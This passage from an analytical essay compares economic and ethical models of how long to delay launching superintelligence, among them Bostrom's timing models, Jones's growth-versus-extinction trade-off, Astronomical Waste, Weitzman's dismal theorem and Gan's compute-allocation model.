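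| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recomputed the results found the error, and the formula gives 31.4. Bostrom also tries more extreme starting risks. At 1 percent, it is best to launch immediately unless the risk is falling by 99 percent a year. At 99 percent, the best wait ranges from about a year to 58 years, but with no safety progress it is best never to launch.

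In the column for a 50 percent starting risk, the wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If it falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, so waiting is not worthwhile. If it falls by 90 percent a year, the first year removes 45 points and the second only 4.5, so there is soon little risk left to remove by waiting.

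A government that weighs the remaining risk from AI against deaths during the delay should stop waiting once alignment research becomes slow enough. Many advocates of a pause conclude the opposite. Lifland, for example, wants many years of slowdown because he thinks alignment research won't succeed quickly. Slow research does require a longer wait if the government must bring the risk down to a fixed level.

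### Discounting, quality of life and extra years

Bostrom then varies what people value, first by giving less weight to years further in the future, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. This greatly shrinks the benefit of a successful launch, most of which arrives centuries from now. Discounting has less effect on the value of the next few decades of ordinary life, which a failed launch would destroy. The best wait therefore gets longer.

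Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which shortens the wait. Finally, he allows for diminishing value, so ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and he uses estimates from health economics to represent this caution. Each row of the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

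| What people value | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Now | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Now | 6.7 years | Now | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

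Bostrom says these changes don't overturn his basic result that long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety progress is neither too fast nor too slow. This fits the columns where the risk falls by 10 percent a year. But when a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, a discount rate alone changes the advice from launching today to waiting 29 years.

Impatience can also lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good a government expects life after launch to be. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after launch is no better than life now. If it is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

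The risk remaining at launch is high by the standards people borrow from other industries. With all the adjustments in the table, a government that starts with a 50 percent risk and reduces it by 10 percent a year would launch when the risk reached 20.6 percent. If it halved the risk every year, it would launch at about 4 percent.

### A simple stopping rule

A shorter calculation gives nearly the same answers. Ignore the value of life before the launch, and suppose that all that matters is reaching the world after it. The chance of getting there is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

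e^(−mt)(1 − p(t))

Here m is the background hazard. Waiting a little longer reduces the chance of surviving the wait at a proportional rate of m. It raises the chance of a successful launch at a proportional rate of rp/(1 − p), because p falls at rate r. The total is largest when the two rates are equal, so the government should launch when

rp/(1 − p) = m

or, rearranged, when the risk has fallen to p = m/(m + r). If the risk is already below that level, it should launch today. Bostrom reaches the same threshold as the limit of his own model when life after launch becomes infinitely good, except that his discount rate is added to m. Even an infinite prize therefore doesn't always justify an immediate launch, because a failed launch loses the prize.

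For the running example's starting risk of 20 percent, the stopping rule gives these results:

| Background hazard | Rate at which risk falls | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 20% a year | 11.1% | 2.9 years |
| 0.01% a year | 20% a year | 0.05% | 30 years |
| 2.5% a year | 2% a year | 55.6% | None |

With Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 percent a year, the government waits about three years. (His full formula gives 3.1.) If the government counts only threats to the survival of humanity, and puts those at 0.01 percent a year, it waits 30 years. This change reflects a judgment about which deaths count as losses. Deaths from cancer and old age no longer count, because humanity survives them. The last row counts individual deaths again but changes a factual estimate, the rate at which research reduces the risk. At 2 percent a year, waiting reduces the risk too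 little to be worthwhile, even though the starting risk of catastrophe is the same.

Binder published a timing model with this structure in 2021. Bostrom summarises it as weighing the danger that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. In Binder's model, the best launch date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the rule above. However, Binder's background hazard is a danger to humanity as a whole, while Bostrom's is an individual's chance of dying. Switching from one hazard to the other can change the best wait between three years and 30, even if beliefs about AI stay the same.

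People who count only humanity's survival can still disagree about the yearly risk of extinction. Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 percent a year again gives a wait of about 18 years, but there is no long record of extinctions to help anyone choose between 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent.

### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. That is close to the 0.75 percent Carlsmith uses. But the hazard in Bostrom's model is 2.5 percent a year, more than three times as high, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year.

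The discrepancy arises because Bostrom needs a death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, and he keeps it constant for simplicity. Real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age. A constant rate moves many deaths decades earlier, which exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. At 0.75 percent a year, the best wait in the running example goes back up to the eight or nine years given earlier. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

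In the running example, the first year of delay is equivalent to saving about 300 million lives, while 62 million people die during that year. A year's delay can therefore be worthwhile even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths immediately. It probably wouldn't have, since Bostrom notes that new medicines need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world.

The hazard could also change during the wait. Bostrom supposes that researchers might find a way to slow ageing by 90 percent without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In the running example, a tenfold reduction in the hazard lengthens the best wait from about three years to 14. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though Bostrom admits it could considerably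 postpone the best launch date. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the dead for later revival would justify a longer wait, but he gave no probability.

He thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall as AI approaches superintelligence, because weaker systems could spread biological weapons or help start a war. If those dangers doubled the death rate to 5 percent, the best wait in the running example would fall to zero.

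### Pausing late

In the calculations so far, the risk falls at a constant rate. But Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, at 25 percent for another year, at 5 or 10 percent for five years, and at 2 percent after that.

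The best pause in these scenarios ranges from zero to 6.3 years, and it is never longer than 1.3 years for a system that starts with a 20 percent risk. These figures are less precise than they look. Of the 44 nonzero pauses in Bostrom's table, 32 last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where he assumed progress would slow down. In the model, a government should usually stop waiting when progress slows, but the timing of that slowdown is a guess that Bostrom supplies as an input.

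Bostrom also considers building such a system faster and then pausing before launch, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, developers would normally take ten years to build the system, while the risk fell by 5 percent a year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and the government can speed up development as much as it likes, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

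That advice depends on research being slow until the final system exists. Amodei thinks current models already give researchers an almost endless supply of insight. If he is right, the period of fast research has begun, and slowing down now could have the benefits that Bostrom expects only from a late slowdown.

A fixed pause also leaves no room to act on what researchers learn during it. In another version of the model, the government does not know the starting risk, which could be from 1 to 99 percent, and it tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. The government launches early if the tests keep going well and late if they don't. Compared with the best fixed pause, the average wait is up to two years shorter or two years longer, depending on the scenario, and people do slightly better in every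 scenario. This gives some support to PauseAI and others who prefer an exit condition to a date. But the government learns from the tests only how dangerous the system probably is. It still needs a threshold for launching, which again depends on the value of life before and after launch.

### The bargain that kills 97 percent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that readers can interpret the probability of doom as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter on LessWrong, where he posted the paper, argued that if a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worth taking, then so is a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because the plan's survivors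 could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. The comparison leaves out how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, which his later models or discussion take into account. He also argued that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers match. A lottery in which some die and others live for centuries also produces extreme inequality, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance.

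These replies answer the charge that he endorses a 97 percent risk, but they work less well against the commenter's follow-up that the later models have the same feature at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. In the running example, the launch goes ahead at 11.1 percent, or about 900 million expected deaths. Someone who would refuse to kill 900 million people so that the others could live much longer might still accept the gamble, but needs a moral reason for treating the two differently. The model doesn't provide one, because it adds up years of life without regard to how people lose them.

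### Whether the delay would ever end

The same commenter worried that the government would never launch. Suppose the government runs the model today and gets a three-year delay. A year later, the people then alive also have an average of 40 years left, so running the model again gives another three-year delay. If the government did this every year, the delay would never end.

If the risk falls as the model assumes, the government reaches the launch threshold on the date it originally chose. The threshold stays fixed because the hazard and the rate of progress it depends on don't change, while the risk falls closer to it each year. In the running example, the best wait is 2.9 years today. After one year, the risk is down to 16.4 percent and the remaining wait is 1.9 years.

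The worry is justified if the expected progress never arrives. A government that put the risk at 20 percent every year, and always expected it to start falling by 20 percent a year, would postpone the launch forever. To be consistent, it would have to lower its estimate of the rate of progress. On Bostrom's assumptions, it should then launch, because it would have no reason to expect waiting to help. Many people would instead conclude from several years of failed safety research that the launch should wait, and a precautionary rule with a fixed risk limit would support that conclusion.

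Bostrom describes two other ways a delay could continue indefinitely. People often discount the next few minutes or days far more steeply than the distant future, so they may keep postponing a launch, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. And if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to need superintelligence soon, each new group may leave the launch to its successors. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion might keep postponing the launch.

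### Future generations and consent

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that the calculation omits things ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

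Bostrom sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, and said he wouldn't defend it as correct, all things considered. He thinks philosophers can learn from working out what each part implies. He noted that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis, which he left for future work. He also argued that governments mostly serve their current citizens and care little about people who might live in future millennia. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

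Habryka has the stronger argument in that last exchange, because even a small concern for the future changes the result a great deal. A commenter tested this with a 20 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The best launch date for people now alive is eight months away and gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6 to 6.3 percent.

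The running example is just as sensitive. An individual's chance of being alive after launch is 80 percent if the government launches today, 82.6 percent with the best wait and 79.8 percent with a seven-year wait. Launching now and waiting seven years are therefore almost equally good for people alive today, but the choice matters enormously for future generations because the wait cuts the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 4.9 percent. Other models include those generations directly, along with the effects of economic growth.

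Averages also leave out conflicts between people alive today. By the stopping rule, anyone in the running example with more than a 5 percent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while a healthy 20-year-old should prefer to wait about 20 years. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing view that a life is complete at around 70, and that the young therefore have the stronger claim, because old age would be very different if people kept their health.

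He assumes that everyone would share in the longer lives, which another commenter doubted. If only one person in ten got 1,400 years and the others still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77 percent. The calculation would favour launching at any risk of death below that, even though nine people in ten would face the risk for no benefit.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. That is reasonable, but who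 decides affects the launch date as well as its legitimacy. Most people have a lower chance of dying this year than the average, because deaths are concentrated among the old. If everyone voted purely for their own survival, the majority would probably choose a longer wait than the one that is best on average.

### How long a wait can be worthwhile

The stopping rule can exclude some delays even if nobody knows how fast safety research will go. In the running example, waiting can remove at most a 20 percent risk, so a wait in which more than 20 percent of people die is worse than launching today. At a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, that limit is reached after about nine years. If the risk falls at a steady rate, the best wait is at most 3.2 years, whatever the rate.

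Someone who accepts those two numbers can reject the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* and the 20-year delay in *A Narrow Path* without knowing anything about safety productivity. At a hazard of 0.75 percent, the general limit rises to 30 years, which rules out neither. At 0.01 percent, it is more than 2,000 years, far longer than any serious proposal.

Precautionary arguments usually give only the 20 percent risk of catastrophe. That number is compatible with launching today, in three years or in 30, so the indeterminacy critique is right that catastrophe risk alone doesn't determine how long to wait. But the critique is wrong if it means that no definite delay can be derived, because one follows once somebody also specifies a background hazard and a rate of safety progress. Evidence might eventually settle the rate, but the hazard depends partly on whether the deaths of individuals count or only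 the end of humanity. A government that wants to avoid that question can set a risk limit first, as Gan does, and derive the delay from it.

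## Models that count economic growth and future generations

Bostrom's 2026 models count the years of life that existing people would gain or lose. Economists also put a value on the growth that AI could bring, and some philosophers count everyone who might live later. Including either of these can move the recommended margin by decades, even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

### Growth against a risk of extinction

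Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The AI Dilemma* how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In the 2023 working paper, he supposes that the AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction, a figure he describes as "completely made up". To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI, and if it survives, people enjoy the higher consumption forever.

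Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years the person might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v starts at about 6. With δ at 1 percent, the expected loss of life in the first year of AI is therefore worth about 6 percent of consumption, while growth raises consumption by 10 percent.

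As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never pass a fixed ceiling. At 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

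| Curvature | Best running time at 1% risk a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Best running time at 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | None |

At a 1 percent yearly risk, changing the curvature from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable total risk from one in three to one in 25. Beliefs about AI are the same in both cases, and only the value of being 55 times richer differs. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is above 1.67 percent, the harm outweighs the benefit even in the first year, and society should not run the AI at all, whatever the curvature.

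Poorer people would also accept more risk than richer people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only up to about 0.8 percent. Jones points out that most people in history consumed far less than today's American average, and that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble. A single limit for the whole world would therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others, even if everyone agreed about the danger.

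### When AI also prevents deaths

Jones's second model is closer to the running example because the whole risk falls at launch. Society either adopts the AI immediately or never does. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Adopting it raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year or, in an extreme case, makes consumption infinite at once. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which adopting the AI is still better than never having it.

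| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower two rows, because wellbeing there has a ceiling and 10 percent growth already takes people most of the way to it. In the top row, where the curvature is exactly 1, a society offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he favours higher curvatures.

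In Jones's model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than greater wealth does. At a curvature of 2, halving the death rate raises that risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that deaths prevented and deaths from extinction are in the same units, so the gain from longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

These limits imply very different delays. The 20 percent risk in the running example is too high for a society with a curvature of 2 that expects only growth from the AI. If its limit stayed at 4.9 percent, it would have to wait seven years for the risk to fall below that. With a curvature of 3, it would have to wait almost 12 years. If the society also expected the AI to halve the death rate, it could launch today with either curvature.

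Those are minimum delays. The best delay could be longer, because a launch that is better than never having AI may still be worse than a launch a year later. Jones acknowledges that his analysis leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model to include a pause for safety work. In his first results, a coding error made the program settle on answers that were only locally best. After he corrected it in August 2025, the best pause was longer than zero in some cases.

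Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that they might want stricter limits.

### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones works, compares this with American GDP of about $86,000 per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, the spending can be spread over that time, and Jones concludes that 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if he gives no weight to future generations.

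The best amount to spend on safety varies a great deal with the assumptions. *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, Klement's newsletter for investors, reports several of Jones's results. If the risk over the next ten years is half Jones's main figure, the best spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. If safety measures can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9 percent. If people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it is 29.5 percent.

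Jones supports his case with the precedent of the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If the measures had removed that risk entirely, the country would have paid about 13 percent of GDP for each percentage point. The $10 million value of life implies that a point is worth about 116 percent of GDP. The precedent shows that governments will pay a lot to prevent deaths, but it supports a much smaller budget than that value does.

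Neither figure is a length of delay. A government could spend 5 percent of GDP on alignment research without slowing AI development. It could also count a pause as part of that spending, but it would then have to work out the cost of a year of lost growth.

### Everyone who might ever live

Bostrom made the best-known argument about future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than twenty years before his models of launch dates. The paper starts with an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support enormous numbers of people if humanity eventually settles it. On Bostrom's most cautious estimate, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

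Bostrom then argues that the same reasoning supports safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concludes that, for someone who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

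The exchange rate is easy to reproduce. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. Launching after t years, with a risk p of losing everything, has an expected value of

(1 − p) × (1,000,000,000 − t)

One percentage point of p is worth 1 percent of a billion years, or 10 million years. It is worth more if the future is longer.

In the running example, launching today would sacrifice a fifth of that expected value. Waiting up to about 200 million years would therefore be better than launching now, as long as the research succeeded and nothing else went wrong, so the argument sets no practical upper limit on the delay.

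The example still has a best launch date because its risk falls so quickly. After about 88 years the risk is down to five in a billion, and waiting another year would lower it by less than one in a billion, which is the share of the future lost with each year of delay. If the risk fell at only 2 percent a year, the best wait would be about 760 years. In the model based on individual lives, the same slow progress was a reason to launch at once.

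Danger during the wait does the most to shorten the delay. If some other catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, removing a percentage point of AI risk justifies only about ten years of delay instead of 10 million, and the best wait in the running example falls to the 18 years found earlier. Two people who both put all future generations first can therefore disagree by 70 years because one of them thinks waiting is safe, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show which of them is right.

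Counting future people can also favour taking more risk. Jones increased the weight that society gives the future in his second model. With infinite consumption, a curvature of 2 and no change in death rates, this change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, consistent with Bostrom's argument. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent.

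This happens because longer lives make the future population larger. In Jones's simpler case, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would therefore accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double the human lifespan.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jones compares adopting AI today with never adopting it, while Bostrom compares arriving at the same future sooner or later. A society that rejected AI forever would never have the larger population, but one that waited 20 years for safer AI would lose only 20 years of it, which is trivial beside the whole future. A 91 percent limit is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but not a reason to launch at 91 percent if waiting would help.

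Bostrom recognized in 2003 that his conclusion depends on counting possible people, and that anyone who cares mainly about people already alive faces the trade-off he later modelled.

Governments would struggle to adopt the view that counts everyone. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that it "overshoots", because it would have humanity reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on that and doesn't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Jones's figure of 1 percent of GDP supports the same conclusion. But this more modest argument justifies spending only up to a limit, and a voter who thinks the present generation has already spent enough can use the same analysis to argue against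 spending more.

### Losses with no upper limit

The future in Bostrom's argument is vast but finite. The economist Martin Weitzman studied climate change with no limit to how bad the outcome could be. According to his "dismal theorem" (*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, 2009), the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite under certain conditions, so there is no limit to what society should pay to avoid it.

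The theorem depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, and each loss ten times as large is a hundredth as likely. The expected losses are $100 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion and so on. They add up to about $111 billion, and the largest disasters contribute almost nothing to that total.

Now suppose that each loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely. Successive losses then add $100 billion, $200 billion, $400 billion and so on to the total expected loss, which grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. An analyst can get a finite answer only by deciding that losses above some size are impossible or don't count, and that cap determines the answer. With the same evidence, the expected loss is $1.5 trillion if the cap is $1 quadrillion and $12.7 trillion if the cap is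 a thousand times higher.

Weitzman argued that the probability distributions for real catastrophes have fat tails because people know too little to rule out the worst. Scientists have limited data for estimating how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and he showed that even after they learn from it, extreme outcomes remain more likely than a standard analysis assumes. He concluded that in climate policy these fat tails can easily matter more than the choice of discount rate, which economists had argued about for years.

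William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only when both the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk take special forms (Nordhaus 2010). If the tail is a little thinner, or if the worst outcome is only finitely bad, the expected loss is finite and cost-benefit analysis works again. In Jones's models, for example, each person's loss from extinction is the value of the life they would have had, which is large but finite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

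Weitzman answered an early version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular mathematics. He argued that other mathematical forms would lead to similar conclusions, and he found it disturbing that the standard analysis of climate change seemed almost unaffected by extreme possibilities.

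Nordhaus is right that nobody has to accept an infinite willingness to pay, because it is reasonable to think that the loss has a limit. But Weitzman's concern still applies, because an analyst then has to choose the limit, and the recommended policy may depend more on that choice than on anything scientists have measured.

Applying the theorem to AI extends Weitzman's work, though he presented climate change as the prototype of a wider class of catastrophes. The theorem fits AI awkwardly because a 20 percent chance of extinction is not a remote tail, and if only people now alive count, the harm cannot exceed the loss of their lives. The tail becomes fat only if the value of the future has no known limit. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people's actions might affect an infinite number of others, but he sets the possibility aside.

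Even then, the theorem wouldn't favour delay, because a disaster that AI would have prevented could also be an unlimited loss. Like maximin, the analysis then could not rank launching against waiting.

### What a delay has to buy

The break-even analysis that Sunstein suggests needs less information. Applied to a delay, it gives the reduction in risk that would justify the cost:

required reduction in risk = cost of the delay ÷ loss from the catastrophe

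The government still needs figures for the cost and the loss, but not for the initial probability of the catastrophe, which people disagree about most.

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger brought this approach to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 report for the research organisation RAND. RAND says the report explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing AI disasters, limiting their damage and responding to them to justify the costs. The answer depends greatly on the kind of disaster, and the full title mentions industrial accidents, "9/11s" and extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recalls that he and Frelinger had described incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, all of which he puts well below a national or global catastrophe.

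Suppose a year's delay costs the United States 1 percent of its GDP, roughly $290 billion. The delay would have to prevent about 290 billion-dollar incidents to justify that cost. If each American life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would also justify it. The threat of billion-dollar incidents may well justify better security or emergency planning, but it is unlikely to justify a pause.

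For disasters in between, someone has to estimate the loss. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. These estimates would supply the denominator of the fraction. The method would work better for an attack on the power grid than for extinction, because no one would be left to insure after extinction.

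If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a year's delay leaves people about 8 percent poorer in every later year than they would have been without it. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six years' consumption. At that value, the loss is as bad as a 1.3 percent risk of death. This estimate is close to a worst case for delay, because it assumes that the fast growth never ends and that extra money keeps its value as people get richer. If AI would also have prevented every death during the year, the equivalent risk rises by another 0.75 percentage points.

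The table applies these costs to the running example. In every row except the first, the loss from a catastrophe is the lives of people now alive.

| What a year of delay costs | Risk the year must remove | How long waiting stays worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One year of a billion-year future | 0.0000001 points | 88 years |
| 1% of a year's GDP | 0.009 points | 31 years |
| 5% of a year's GDP | 0.04 points | 23 years |
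| A whole year's GDP | 0.9 points | 7.7 years |
| 8% of consumption in every later year | 1.3 points | 5.5 years |
| The same, plus all deaths during the year | 2.1 points | 3.3 years |

The middle column, unlike the last, does not depend on the invented rate at which the risk falls, so people who disagree about how productive safety research is can still use it. In the last row, the first year of waiting is worthwhile if safety research can remove about a tenth of a 20 percent risk in that time. Someone who opposes even a one-year pause on grounds of cost has to argue that research would achieve less than that, or that the risk is well below 20 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, research would have to remove about two-fifths of it in a year, which is much harder for supporters of a pause to argue.

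## Models that fix a risk limit and derive the delay

A government can set a limit on the danger from AI and work out how long developers need to meet it, without putting a value on AI's benefits. In the running example, a 1 percent limit means a wait of 15 years. Gan does a similar calculation for a company that is already building dangerous AI, where the danger builds up each month and safety research needs chips that the company also uses for its other work.

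The government in Gan's model promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no milestone in AI development by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit comes from the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A delay of more than a year could therefore let China overtake the United States.

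### Compute, safety knowledge and two kinds of danger

At full speed, the company gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it. The model covers the period in the AI Futures Project's worked example, from fully automated coding to AI that beats top human experts. This period takes 18 months at full speed. Stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors, so the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months.

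In Gan's terms, the danger of running an existing model is state hazard, and the danger of advancing to a stronger one is step hazard. Together they give

hazard per month = (h + k × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Here h is the current model's state hazard and k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, both before any safety research. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards. In Gan's main case, what researchers learn from an early model protects every later model equally well.

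The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month when full-speed development begins to 1.20 a month when the final model arrives. If it stayed at that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

### The minimum time

Suppose the company approached its final model so slowly that step hazard almost vanished. The model's state hazard would remain, and it would have to be below the ceiling, c. That requires h × e^(−S) to be no more than c, so the company needs at least ln(h/c) of safety knowledge. Dividing by the fastest possible rate of learning gives the least time in which anyone could meet the ceiling:

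minimum time = ln(h/c) ÷ fastest rate of learning

In Gan's scenario, the final model's unprotected state hazard is 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, and the natural log of that ratio is roughly 4.05.

With the usual 5 percent of compute, safety research adds 0.086 to the stock each month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all the compute into safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and Gan assumes diminishing returns for the other half. The fastest rate is therefore 0.236 a month, and adding 4.05 to the stock at that rate takes 17.2 months. Development may last up to 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 the deadline allows, so the two promises look compatible.

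Halving the risk ceiling adds 2.9 months to the minimum delay, the time needed to halve the hazard once more. Halving safety productivity doubles the minimum delay to about 34 months, longer than the 30 months the deadline allows. If productivity is below 57 percent of the level in Gan's scenario, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. If safety knowledge grew at only 20 percent a year, as in the running example, meeting the same ceiling would take at least 20 years.

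The 17.2 months is a minimum length for the whole development period, not for a delay. Development takes 18 months even at full speed, so the formula doesn't show that any delay is necessary. The formula also understates the time the company would need, because it assumes that all the compute goes to safety research throughout, leaving none for building the models. To derive a delay, Gan has to specify a policy that divides compute between the two.

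### Learning first, then developing

Under the policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year and builds nothing stronger. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Compute has quadrupled during the wait, so capability research that would have taken half the company's compute now takes one eighth. In the strictest version, the rest goes to safety research until development ends.

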